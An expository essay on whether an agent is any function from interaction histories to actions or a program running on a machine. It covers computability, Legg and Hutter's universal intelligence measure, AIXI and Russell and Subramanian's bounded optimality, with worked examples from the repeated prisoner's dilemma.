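# Agents as strategies in environments, and whether a finite strategy is a computable program

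## Agents, environments and computable functions

In artificial intelligence and game theory, an agent is anything that acts in an environment and takes in information from it. *Agents and Environments*, part of a textbook on AI, gives a dog, a lamp and a corporation as examples. Theorists often ignore the agent's body and inner workings and consider only the rule that determines its next action from everything that has happened so far. Mathematically, this rule is a function. A function turns inputs into outputs, as a program does, but it doesn't have to come with a finite text that a machine can run. Authors differ on whether an agent's rule must be a program. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in their definition of machine intelligence, allow any function of the right type. Others use the word "agent" only for the program itself. Dimiter Dobrev, in his definition of AI, settled on a rule of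 fixed length that any number of different programs can carry out.

### Histories, strategies and value

At each step, the agent chooses an action and the environment returns an observation. The *history* is the finite sequence of actions and observations so far, and is empty at the start. A *strategy* is a function from histories to actions, or to probabilities of actions if the agent randomises. An *environment* is a function from a history and the latest action to the next observation, or to its probabilities. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) uses these definitions, as does newer work such as *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026). *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (Majeed, 2021) treats agents and environments as the same type of thing, so a player's opponent in a game can serve as that player's environment. Majeed restricts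 only the inputs and outputs of the two functions, so the definition does not require either to be computable.

*Agents and Environments* illustrates a strategy with a household agent that buys toilet paper. The agent orders four dozen rolls if fewer than five dozen are in stock and the price is below 90% of its average over the last 20 days. Otherwise, it orders one dozen if fewer than a dozen are in stock, and nothing if a dozen or more are. Its action can therefore depend on earlier prices as well as today's price and stock.

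Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards, uses "policy" for what game theory calls a "strategy". Abel and colleagues also see "no real distinction between an agent and a policy". Much of reinforcement learning uses the word more narrowly. In *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026), a policy assigns to each state of the agent a fixed probability distribution over actions, which does not change with time. If the history determines the state, such a policy is a special case of a strategy, one that gives the same output after any two histories ending in the same state. The toilet-paper rule is not such a policy if the state is only today's price and stock, but it is one if the state also includes the prices of the last 20 days.

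To compare strategies one needs a score. Each step brings a *reward*, a number that either arrives with the observation or follows from the action and the observation together. Over an endless interaction the rewards of good and bad strategies alike can add up to infinity, so theorists usually *discount* them: they pick a number γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 and put the weight γ^t on the reward at step t. Counting steps from zero, the *value* of a strategy in an environment is the expected sum

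r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + γ³·r₃ + …

where the expectation averages over any randomness on either side. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the sum cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.9 that ceiling is 10, and everything after the first hundred steps together adds less than 0.0003.

*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) allows any sequence of weights with a finite sum. For example, giving weight 1 to the first m steps and 0 to all later ones sets a fixed lifetime. A strategy's *horizon* is the number of steps over which it is defined, trained or scored. Discounting by γ^t leaves the horizon infinite, since no step is the last. *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies* (Dargaj and Simonsen, 2020) instead scores endless games by the long-run average payoff, which is unaffected by any finite opening stretch, even though discounting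 gives the opening the most weight.

### The prisoner's dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, game theory's best-known small example, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) labels the four payoffs T (temptation), R (reward), P (punishment) and S (sucker), and requires T > R > P > S. Their customary values are 5, 3, 1 and 0.

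| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| Player defects | T = 5 | P = 1 |

A player does better by defecting whatever the other player does, getting 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Yet if both defect, they get 1 each, when they would have got 3 each by cooperating.

In the repeated version, the same two players play every round and see all earlier moves. Each player is an agent in an environment, with the other player's move as the observation and the payoff as the reward. Strategies can now depend on what the other player has done. GRIM, for example, cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever. Suppose the game has no last round and both players discount by γ. Against GRIM, cooperating forever is worth 3/(1 − γ). Defecting at once earns 5 and then at most 1 a round,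 for a total of at most 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperating does at least as well whenever γ is 1/2 or more, and delaying the defection leads to the same comparison at a later round. Cooperating forever is then a *best response* to GRIM, meaning that no other strategy does better against it.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Nash saw in the early 1950s that a fixed discount rate is equivalent to a fixed chance that the game stops after each round. For example, γ = 1/2 describes a game in which a coin flip decides whether to continue. But if both players know in advance which round is the last, defection is best in that round whatever came before, so cooperating in the round before it gains nothing. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first, provided each player continues to believe the other is rational.

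### Counting the strategies for three steps

Suppose an agent interacts with an environment for three rounds. In each round, it takes action C or D and then receives observation c or d. It has seen nothing before its first action, c or d before its second, and cc, cd, dc or dd before its third. The last observation comes after the final action, so it can't affect any choice. A strategy therefore chooses one of two actions for each of 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 observation sequences, which gives 2^7 = 128 strategies.

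However, a history by definition includes the agent's own past actions. Each round of the repeated prisoner's dilemma therefore has four possible outcomes, so Dargaj and Simonsen count 4^T histories of length T. Over three rounds, the agent can face 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 histories before acting, which gives 2^21 = 2,097,152 functions from histories to actions.

Both counts are right. They differ because the larger one also counts choices of action at histories that the agent's own rule prevents it from reaching. If a strategy opens with C, no opponent can bring it to the history "D, then c", but a function on all 21 histories must still name an action there. Only 7 of the 21 histories can arise when the agent follows a given function, one for each observation sequence, because the rule and the observations together fix the agent's past actions. The actions at the other 14 can be chosen in 2^14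 = 16,384 ways without changing what the agent does, so the smaller count of 128 becomes 128 × 16,384 = 2,097,152. This is why *Agents and Environments* can include past commands in the history and still describe the rule as a function from what the agent perceives to what it does.

The idle entries do matter for some purposes. An agent that randomises cannot work out its past actions from its observations, so its history has to record them. Game theorists also care about positions that never come up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a player who always defects, facing one who would cooperate only after the first had cooperated at, say, the fifteenth position. They play just as two permanent defectors would, but some of these unused plans would be foolish to carry out, and a stricter notion of equilibrium excludes them.

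The number of strategies grows fast with the number of steps but stays finite. For n steps there are 2^n − 1 observation sequences, and at ten steps the number of strategies already has 308 digits.

### What a program can compute

In a 1936 paper, Alan Turing gave the standard account of what a machine can compute. A *Turing machine*, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* describes it, has a finite number of internal states and a tape of squares, each blank or holding one symbol. It follows a finite table of rules, each of which specifies, for one combination of current state and scanned symbol, which symbol to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. Two states are enough for a machine that prints 0, 1, 0, 1 forever on a blank tape. If 0 stands for cooperation and 1 for defection, the machine prints the moves of a player who alternates between them.

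A function is *computable* if some Turing machine halts on every input with the right output on its tape. A program *implements* a strategy if it outputs the strategy's action on every history, and a strategy is computable if some program implements it. Dargaj and Simonsen use the same definition, in which the machine receives the history and must halt with the action. If a program runs forever on even one history, it outputs no action there and so implements no strategy. For an agent that randomises, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) instead requires the probability of each action after each history to be a computable function.

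These definitions put no limit on the machine's tape or running time, so some computable functions would need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply. This makes negative results strong, because if no Turing machine computes a function, no computer that anyone could build will compute it either, at least if Turing's model captures what computers do. Most computer scientists go further and accept the Church–Turing thesis, which says that the model captures every method of calculation.

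Turing also showed how to turn any machine's table of rules into a single number, different for each machine. Because a number can be written on a tape, he could describe a *universal* machine, which reads the description of any other machine and carries out that machine's steps. A "program" is then a text for the universal machine, and it can take another program, or itself, as input.

That possibility leads to the *halting problem* of deciding whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Each case has a definite yes or no answer, but no program gets every case right. Suppose a program H did. Given the texts of a program p and an input x, H would always halt, with "yes" if p halts on x and "no" if it does not. We could then write a program D that takes a text p, runs H on p with p itself as the input, and loops forever if H outputs "yes" but halts if H outputs "no". When D is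 given its own text, both outcomes are contradictory. If D halts, H must have output "no", so D does not halt. If D runs forever, H must have output "yes", so D does halt. Therefore H cannot exist. Turing's own proof used a closely related problem, whether a machine will go on printing digits forever.

A function that no program can compute may still be *limit-computable*, which means that a program can output a series of answers that changes only finitely often and settles on the right one, though the program never announces that it has finished. The halting problem is an example. One can run the program in question for more and more steps, guessing "it never halts" until it halts and "it halts" from then on. The guess changes at most once and is eventually right, but nobody watching a string of "never halts" can tell whether that answer is final. For functions with real-number values, the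 answers need only converge to the true value. Leike and Hutter compare such a program to an "anytime algorithm", which one can stop at any moment for a preliminary answer. They also note that limit-computable functions are the hardest an ordinary Turing machine can approximate, and that anything harder needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that solves the halting problem.

*Kolmogorov complexity* is another standard example. The complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that outputs x on a chosen universal machine. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has low complexity, since a short loop prints it. Most strings can't be compressed this much, and at every length n at least one string can't be compressed at all, because there are 2^n strings of n bits and only 2^n − 1 programs shorter than n bits. Choosing a different universal machine changes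 K(x) by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translator between the two machines. This constant matters little for long strings but can be larger than the complexity of a short one.

No program computes K(x), the length of the shortest program that outputs x. If one did, another short program could use it to search for the first string whose complexity exceeds a million bits and print that string. This searching program would be far shorter than a million bits, which contradicts the string's complexity. But K is limit-computable. A program can estimate K(x) by running all programs in rotation and recording the length of the shortest one that has output x so far. The estimate never rises and eventually reaches the true value, but there is no general way to tell when it has. Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which Leike and Hutter build on, uses program length to weight hypotheses.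 A program of n bits gets the weight 2^(−n), so each extra bit halves the weight.

### More strategies than programs

A program is a finite text in a finite alphabet, so one can list all programs from shortest to longest, and alphabetically within each length, giving each one a number. A set whose members can be numbered this way is *countable*. An endless interaction has infinitely many histories, but they are also countable, as Majeed notes, because each is finite.

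Without a horizon, there are uncountably many strategies. Suppose the two actions are still C and D, the histories are numbered h₁, h₂, h₃, …, and a list s₁, s₂, s₃, … contains every strategy. We can define a new strategy that, on each history hₙ, takes the action that sₙ does not take there. The new strategy differs from s₁ on h₁, from s₂ on h₂, and in general from sₙ on hₙ, so it is not on the list. Therefore no list can contain every strategy. Georg Cantor introduced this *diagonal argument* to show that the real numbers are uncountable, and the program D in the halting proof uses the same argument.

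Programs can be put in a list, and each implements at most one strategy, so the computable strategies can be listed too. The set of all strategies is uncountable, which leaves uncountably many without a program. This remains true if we ignore differences in idle entries, which turned 128 into two million. There are uncountably many endless sequences of moves such as C, C, D, C, …, and for each one there is an agent that plays it regardless of what it observes. Any two of these agents play differently.

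"Most strategies have no program" also has an exact meaning in terms of probability. If a separate flip of a fair coin determines the action on each history, the resulting strategy has a program with probability zero. Any particular strategy has probability zero, because infinitely many flips would have to match it. Only countably many strategies have programs, and countably many zeros add up to zero.

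A program that follows the diagonal argument, running the nth program on the nth history and doing the opposite, may never finish, because some programs on the list never halt on some histories. The halting problem is undecidable, so no program can identify all of these cases in advance. The strategies without programs are mostly endless tables of arbitrary choices that nobody could describe or would want to follow. Counting alone does not show whether any of them is worth playing.

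## The view that an agent is any function from histories to actions

The broadest definition makes an agent the same thing as a strategy, whether or not a program implements it. The case for this starts from what reaches the environment. The next observation depends on the history and the latest action, and it doesn't depend on how the agent arrived at that action. If λ is the agent's strategy and e the environment, the probability of a history is a product:

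λ(a₀ | h₀) · e(o₁ | h₀, a₀) · λ(a₁ | h₁) · e(o₂ | h₁, a₁) · …

Here h₀ is the empty history, and each later h adds one action and one observation. Abel and colleagues use this product to pick out the histories that a given agent and environment can produce together. The agent appears in it only as λ. Two agents with the same strategy therefore meet the same histories with the same probabilities in every environment, and earn the same expected reward. This is true even if one is a clever algorithm and the other an enormous table of ready-made answers, so a definition meant for comparing how well agents do can ignore that difference.

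A strategy also contains more information than a record of behaviour. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, describe a game in which a player wins two tossed coins by correctly guessing how many will land heads. With fair coins, guessing one head wins half the time, and guessing none or two wins a quarter of the time. Suppose one player always guesses one out of habit, and another guesses one because she has worked out the odds. Against fair coins, their records might never differ. But after fifty rounds of double heads, the second player would change her guess and the first would not, so their strategies differ even if that history never occurs.

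### Legg and Hutter's framework

Legg and Hutter wanted a measure of intelligence that would apply to any system, including machines with senses and bodies unlike ours. They collected experts' definitions of human intelligence and summarized them as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then defined each part of the phrase mathematically.

In each cycle the environment sends a perception, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action from a finite set. The agent is a probability measure π over actions given the history. For example, π(a₂ | o₁r₁a₁o₂r₂) is the probability that its second action is a₂, after two perceptions and one earlier action. A deterministic agent gives probability 1 to a single action after each history. Legg and Hutter place no other restrictions on the agent. They allow π to be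 an algorithm that prints the digits of √e, a human pushing buttons on a keyboard, or an incomputable function. They remark that in artificial intelligence the agent will be a machine, which makes π computable, but they don't include this in the definition.

The reward sets the agent's goal. An agent that has to learn what earns reward can pursue any goal a tester sets, much as an animal can learn different tricks for the same treats. This leaves open how to weigh early rewards against late ones. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per cycle with one that explores for 80 cycles at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per cycle. After 100 cycles, the first has a total reward of about 90 and the second has 36. After 1,000 cycles, the second is ahead, with 936 to about 900.

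Discounting by γ^t would settle such cases, but it requires choosing γ. With γ = 0.95 an agent plans only about 20 cycles ahead, and for any such limit some task requires planning further ahead. Legg and Hutter therefore drop the discount and consider only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. The value V(π, μ) of agent π in environment μ is then the expected total reward. The preference between early and late rewards now depends on the environment. One that gives rewards of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on favours quick learners, while one that gives a single reward after a million cycles favours patient agents.

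Legg and Hutter are much stricter with environments than with agents, since they require an environment's probabilities to be computable. Without this condition, the environments would be uncountable, and some would have no finite description, so nobody could test an agent in those on a computer. Most would also have no structure for an agent to learn. Environments that meet the condition can still be random. No program prints the results of a real series of coin flips, but a program can easily compute that each result has probability 1/2. Legg and Hutter also respond to the objection that the physical world might not be computable. They answer that no known law of physics requires an incomputable process, and that even if one did, a computable approximation would be accurate over a huge range of situations.

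### The score Υ

An agent's *universal intelligence*, written with the Greek capital upsilon, is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ with bounded total reward. V(π, μ) stands for the ability to achieve goals, and the sum for the wide range of environments. The remaining factor decides how much each environment counts. Some weighting is unavoidable, because infinitely many environments cannot all have the same positive weight and still give a finite sum. Legg and Hutter number the environments and take K(μ) to be the Kolmogorov complexity of the number. An environment with a complexity of 10 bits gets a weight of 1/1,024, and one with 20 bits gets less than a millionth. They use a universal machine on which no program is the beginning of another. On such a machine the weights add up to less than 1, so Υ always lies between 0 and 1.

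Υ gives simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone answers 10, yet the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also yields 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and it continues with 58. Under this weighting, an agent that applies the razor by starting from simple hypotheses will do better on average.

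A complex environment can be easy to do well in. Legg and Hutter imagine one with an intricate structure that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so even an agent that does nothing is optimal. They still weight environments by complexity, because Occam's razor applies to models of the whole environment, including the parts that don't affect the reward.

Υ also averages over environments the agent might have faced, so an agent can't get a high score through luck. In another of their examples, a questioner points to \$10 notes one at a time and hands each over if you answer "yes". By the thirteenth note any sensible person says "yes" again, but this time the questioner shoots anyone who does. Someone not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might survive. Υ includes this environment, but gives more weight to the simpler one in which "yes" always pays.

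### How the score ranks simple agents

Υ is not computable because K is not, so Legg and Hutter compare agents by argument. They place an agent that chooses its actions uniformly at random near the bottom, above only an agent that tried to fail. The random agent scores above zero because some environments give reward whatever it does, but it does not exploit even simple regularities.

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that played chess at world-champion level, also scores very low. Its value in the chess environment is high, but that environment has little weight because it is fairly complex, and Deep Blue gets little reward elsewhere. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very basic learner, which keeps a table of the average reward that has followed each action after each observation. In nine cycles out of ten, the learner takes the action with the best average for the current observation, and otherwise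 it acts at random. They expect this learner to beat the random agent in almost all environments.

The basic learner can't relate its current action to its previous one. Legg and Hutter show why this matters with an environment that has two actions, up and down, and nothing to observe. In cycle k, the agent receives a reward of 2^(−k) if its latest action differs from the one before, and otherwise receives nothing. The best strategy is to alternate. But the basic learner's table has only two entries, one for each action. Suppose its first change, from up to down, is rewarded. The learner attributes the reward to "down" and from then on plays down 95% of the time, for as long as "down" has the higher entry in the table. It then changes action in about one cycle in ten, so it can do worse in this environment than the random agent, which changes in half of them.

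A learner whose table also covers the last two cycles, including its own actions, can discover that alternating between up and down is rewarded, provided the table ignores the exact size of past rewards, since every reward in this environment is a new number. Legg and Hutter therefore rank it above the basic learner, and expect longer histories to raise the score further.

Memory is not enough if an agent looks only at its next reward. In a second environment, a playground slide, an agent that rests at the bottom in cycle k earns 2^(−k−4). An agent that climbs in cycle k earns nothing then, but it slides down in the next cycle and earns 2^(−k−1). Over the first two cycles, resting twice earns 3/64, while climbing and then sliding earns 16/64. A learner that always chooses the best next reward stays at the bottom, except when one of its random actions sends it up. A learner that plans two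 rewards ahead climbs, and so ranks higher again.

Legg and Hutter offer these rankings to show that their measure matches intuition, but the rankings are not theorems. A bigger table takes longer to fill, so in an environment where only the latest observation matters, the basic learner may earn more reward early on, and the early rewards may be most of the total. They acknowledge that for more complex agents it is usually hard to prove which scores higher, and they don't say where a human would rank.

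### AIXI

At the top of the scale is AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had devised some years earlier. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, writes it in one line for an agent with a fixed lifetime of m cycles, in each of which the agent acts first. In cycle k, AIXI takes the action

aₖ = argmax(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] · W

where each bracket after a maximum or a sum names what it runs over, "argmax" means the action that achieves the maximum, and

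W = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), summed over all programs q with U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ.

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. Each program q is a candidate environment. When the universal machine U runs q on a list of actions, it prints the observations and rewards that would follow. A program of length ℓ(q) bits has weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), and W is the total weight of all programs that would print the whole sequence, including the part that has already happened. Programs that contradict the past are therefore excluded, which is how AIXI learns. The square brackets contain the reward still to come. The sums average it over possible perceptions, and the maxima choose the best action at each later point. The sums and maxima alternate because a later action can depend on what the agent has seen by then.

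Suppose there are two cycles, two actions C and D, and only two candidate programs. The first program is two bits long and gives a reward of 1/2 for each C and none for D. The second is three bits long and gives a reward of 1/2 for each D and none for C. Their weights are 1/4 and 1/8. If AIXI opens with C, it can tell from the reward which program is running and choose a second action that earns 1/2. Its total reward is then 1 under the first program and 1/2 under the second, so the weighted sum is 1/4 · 1 + 1/8 · 1/2 = 5/16. Opening with D gives only 4/16, and so does playing C twice regardless of the first reward. AIXI therefore opens with C and switches to D if C earns nothing.

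That calculation also shows how AIXI maximises Υ. The figure 5/16 is the reward AIXI expects when it doesn't know which environment it is in. It is also the weighted sum of the strategy's values in each environment, and Υ is calculated the same way. Hutter's *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* proves that the expected reward and the weighted sum are equal for any countable set of environments and any positive weights, so any strategy that is best in the weighted mixture of environments also has the highest weighted sum of values. This sum is Υ if the weights are 2^(−K(μ)) and the environments are those that Υ covers. The one-line formula instead fixes a lifetime and weights individual programs, so the version of AIXI that maximises Υ exactly is the one with Υ's own weights and environments.

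AIXI has the best weighted average across environments, but other strategies beat it in particular ones. In the small example, always playing D earns 1 under the second program, where AIXI earns 1/2. No strategy does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in one, because its weighted average would then exceed the maximum. Hutter also shows that if a strategy does worse than AIXI in only one environment, its gain in any other is at most the loss times the ratio of the first environment's weight to the second's. For example, a strategy that gives up 0.01 in a 10-bit environment could gain at most 0.32 in a 15-bit one, because the weights differ by a factor of 32.

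AIXI's first place under Υ is not independent evidence that AIXI is the most intelligent agent, or that Υ measures intelligence, because Legg and Hutter derived Υ from an earlier ordering of agents that Hutter had constructed to reflect AIXI's equations. The support for Υ has to come from the informal definition and from the plausible ranking of simple agents. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, says that one could call AIXI the most intelligent agent with respect to this measure. Three years earlier he had conceded that "a convincing notion of optimality is still lacking".

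AIXI, the agent at the top of Legg and Hutter's scale, is also uncomputable, so a definition that required agents to be programs would exclude it.

### Agents and environments change places

Reinforcement learning researchers still use this view. Abel and colleagues equate agents with policies, deliberately setting aside accounts of an agent's mechanism, and refer to the "agent functions" that Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian studied in the 1990s. They describe even learning in terms of behaviour, as a switch from one simpler strategy to another as the history grows, whatever happens inside the agent.

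*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) uses a symmetry in the definition. Agents and environments differ only in which signals they send and which they receive, so swapping the labels "action" and "observation" turns every agent into an environment and vice versa. The exchange is exact because the paper allows either side to move first.

An agent's *empowerment* is its influence on what it will observe, and its *plasticity* is the influence of its observations on what it does. Abel and colleagues measure both by how much one side's past signals reduce uncertainty about the other side's next signal. Because agent and environment are defined symmetrically, it follows almost immediately that the agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment, and vice versa. In a poker game between Alice and Bob, each player is the other's environment, so Bob's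 influence over Alice and Alice's responsiveness to Bob are the same quantity. A definition in terms of mechanisms would not support this argument, because poker opponents, mazes and weather systems have no mechanism in common.

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) had already noticed the symmetry between agent and environment and explained that it breaks because only the agent has to maximise a reward. He chose this because humans will eventually be the environment, and they want to dictate to the agent what is good, not the other way round.

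Legg and Hutter's restriction to computable environments also breaks the symmetry, and this is more of a problem. If any function can be an agent, and one agent can be another's environment, then some environments are uncomputable. For example, if two copies of AIXI play the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each is the other's environment, but neither is computable, so neither is among the environments in the other's prior. Υ also leaves out games against AIXI, because it sums only over computable environments.

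"Any function" may also be too broad a definition, even for people who care only about behaviour. A player who always defects is an agent under the definition in the 2025 paper, but has zero plasticity because nothing it observes affects what it does. Abel and colleagues speculate that a system is an agent if and only if its plasticity and empowerment are both above zero, which would exclude this player. This narrower definition would still not refer to programs, because both quantities depend only on the two functions.

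### Agents that nothing could build

A more basic objection is that most of these "agents" could never act. When the interaction has no finite horizon, most strategies have no program, so nothing could carry them out unless some physical process can compute what no Turing machine can. It seems odd to put an endless table of arbitrary entries in the same category as dogs, lamps and corporations, which do things.

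The main reply is that a definition can set an upper limit and leave feasibility as a separate question. Legg and Hutter argue that a resource limit in a definition of intelligence would be either superfluous or wrong. If such limits are unavoidable, every real agent obeys them anyway. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be strange to call the machines built with it unintelligent just because they exceeded an old limit. We also don't usually judge intelligence relative to resources. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, its smaller brain would make it more efficient but not more intelligent. Legg and Hutter regard efficiency as an important but different quantity.

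The philosopher Ned Block described a machine that passes for intelligent in conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. Legg and Hutter respond that if such a machine really did well across a huge range of environments, they would not care how it did so.

Defenders of this view also point to the definition of a random sequence, which is roughly one with no regularity. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity. But if mathematicians defined randomness as passing a fixed list of tests, someone could construct a perfectly regular sequence that passed them all, so it is better to define the ideal and accept that the tests fall short of it.

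AIXI can guide practical work even though no program can compute it. Hutter compares it to perfect play in chess, which would require following every line to the end of the game. No computer can do that, but chess programs approximate it by searching some moves ahead and estimating the rest. Hutter reports that an approximation of AIXI from 2011 learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simplified form of poker by trial and error, without knowing the rules. These are small games, but they show that an uncomputable definition can lead to a working program.

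Abel and colleagues separate the definition of an agent from the set of available agents in their mathematics. They state a reinforcement learning problem as an environment, a measure of performance and a set Λ of available agents, and ask for the best agent in Λ. Λ can contain all functions from histories to actions, or only those that a certain neural network can represent, and "agent" means the same in both cases.

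I think this reply successfully defends the definition, but only by leaving out a good deal. Specifying what belongs to Λ requires notions such as program, memory and running time, which the definition of an agent does not supply. Anyone who wants to know what an actual machine should do has to add them back.

The best available agent may also differ from the one that most resembles the ideal. In the environment that rewards alternation, the ideal agent never repeats an action. Suppose Λ contains only agents with no memory and no clock, which play up with the same probability p in every cycle. Such an agent changes its action with probability 2p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1/2. The best agent in Λ is therefore the random agent, which is near the bottom of Legg and Hutter's ranking. An agent that always repeated the ideal agent's first action would earn nothing.

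The opening argument, that an agent affects its environment only through its behaviour, also assumes that the environment waits for the agent to choose. In Legg and Hutter's framework, time passes in cycles, and each cycle lasts until the agent has chosen, so taking a century rather than a second over each move doesn't change an agent's score. In real environments, the delay matters. One can repair the model by making the cycles very short and adding a "wait" action, so that slowness becomes part of the strategy. But then the same program carries out different strategies on fast and slow computers, and we can't tell which agent we have without knowing what machine it runs on.

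## The view that an agent is a program running on a machine

Two programs can implement the same strategy but differ in ways that matter to their builders or opponents. Suppose a player cooperates in rounds whose number is prime and defects in all others. One program tests a number by trying every smaller number as a divisor, and another stops at the square root. For a prime near a million, the first needs about a million divisions and the second about a thousand. A programmer could also pad either program with text that the machine never executes. All these programs make the same moves on every history, so under the broad definition they are one agent. But they differ in speed, in length (which is a factor in some proposed measures of goal-directedness) and in how much an opponent could learn by reading them.

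A simpler reason to identify the agent with the program, as Dobrev did in his early definition of AI, is that nobody can install a mathematical function on a machine. To make a machine follow a strategy, a designer also has to write a program, and the machine then does whatever that program makes it do in the time available. A definition that mentions neither the program nor the machine leaves out everything the designer controls.

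### The best program for a given machine

In 1995, Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, turned this argument into a mathematical framework. They begin with an *agent function*, which assigns an action to every sequence of percepts and is therefore a deterministic strategy. They then add an *architecture* M, a fixed interpreter that runs an *agent program* l for one time step:

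M(l, internal state, percept) = (new internal state, action)

A physical machine completes only a finite number of instructions in one step. If the program has not reached a decision by the end of the step, the action is null, or the machine repeats its previous action. The agent function Agent(l, M) includes these null actions, so the program l and the machine M together determine it exactly.

Feasible(M) is the set of agent functions that some program implements on the machine M. It is much smaller than the set of computable functions, because the program must produce the right output at the right moment, not just eventually as computability requires.

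A *perfectly rational* agent has the function with the highest value among all functions. A *bounded-optimal* agent has the program with the highest value among all programs that M can run:

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l in M's language

Here E is a class of environments, each with a probability, and V is the expected utility of what happens when M runs l in them.

Russell and Subramanian illustrate the difference with a personal computer playing chess against grandmasters under tournament rules. The perfectly rational agent function gives the moves that earn the most expected points. A program that searches every line to the end of the game would choose the right move, but it might take 10^50 times too long. It would still be searching after it had lost on time, so its agent function is nothing like the ideal one. If the computer has 8 megabytes of program memory, there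 are at most 2^(2^26) programs it could run. That number has over 20 million digits, but it is finite, so at least one program has the best expected score, though nobody knows which.

The agent could instead choose the best computation before each move, allowing for the time the computation takes. The statistician I. J. Good had proposed something close to this. But choosing a computation also takes computation, often more than the original decision. Comparing whole programs avoids this regress because a program's score already reflects the time it spends on every kind of deliberation.

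The main example is a machine that reads the postcode on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. It must sort each letter before the next one arrives, which happens at an unpredictable time. A program is a sequence of rules, each with a running time and a quality, which is the expected reward from following the rule's recommendation. When the next letter arrives, the machine follows the recommendation of the highest-quality rule that has finished running.

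If the deadline is known, the best program is the single best rule that fits. If there is no deadline but each second costs a fixed amount, the best program is the single rule with the highest quality after subtracting its cost. With a random deadline, it can pay to run a quick rule before a slow one. Suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time in the next 10 seconds, and there are three rules:

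| Rule | Quality | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| r₁ | 0.2 | 2 seconds |
| r₂ | 0.5 | 5 seconds |
| r₃ | 0.7 | 7 seconds |

If all three run in order, r₁ finishes after 2 seconds, r₂ after 7, and r₃ never finishes in time. The deadline falls between 2 and 7 seconds with probability 0.5 and later with probability 0.3, so the value is 0.5 · 0.2 + 0.3 · 0.5 = 0.25. Running r₂ alone also gives 0.25, and no sequence does better. Running r₃ alone gives 0.3 · 0.7 = 0.21.

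On a machine twice as fast, r₃ finishes in 3.5 seconds and is worth 0.65 · 0.7 = 0.455. This is now the highest value of any sequence; r₂ alone is worth 0.375. The best program has therefore changed, although the letters, rules and rewards are the same.

Russell and Subramanian also simulated a sorter with 40 neural networks to choose from. The optimal sequence of networks earned about 7% more than the best single network on the same hardware at six letters a minute, the rate at which both did best. They assumed the curve relating running time to accuracy, so the 7% illustrates the method and isn't a measurement of a real sorter.

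A standard that changes with every new computer is awkward for theory, so Russell and Subramanian define a weaker one that ignores constant factors in speed. A program is *asymptotically* bounded-optimal if, on a machine k times faster, it does at least as well as any rival on the original machine in all sufficiently complex environments. They show how to build one program that meets this standard for many kinds of deadline. It runs the best programs for deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more seconds in turn. With the three rules above, it runs r₁, then r₁ again, then r₃, and on a machine four times as fast it beats the best sequence for the random deadline on the original machine. The designer no longer needs to know the deadline in advance, but a fourfold difference in speed matters a lot when the next letter is about to arrive.

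### When two programs are the same agent

Every computable strategy can be implemented by infinitely many programs, because a programmer can always add a comment or an unused calculation. If an agent is the text of its program, correcting a spelling mistake in a comment creates a new agent. Few people would count agents that way. The natural remedy is to group all programs that implement the same strategy, but no algorithm can decide in general whether two programs do.

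No algorithm can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they implement the same strategy. This follows from *Rice's theorem*, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. If a property depends only on the function a program computes, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has the property. Implementing the strategy of always cooperating is such a property. An algorithm that could tell whether any two programs implement the same strategy could decide this property by comparing each program with one that always cooperates, which would contradict the theorem.

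The difficulty also arises with programs that always halt. Given any program p and input x, we can write a player that, after n rounds, runs p on x for n steps, then defects if p has halted and cooperates otherwise. This player always finishes its calculation, and it cooperates forever exactly when p never halts on x. An algorithm that could decide whether any such player always cooperates would therefore solve the halting problem.

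A fixed horizon removes the difficulty if both programs always halt and choose definite actions, and if there are finitely many actions and observations. There are then finitely many histories, so one can run both programs on each and compare the results. Ten rounds of the repeated prisoner's dilemma require 349,525 comparisons, or 1,023 if idle entries don't matter.

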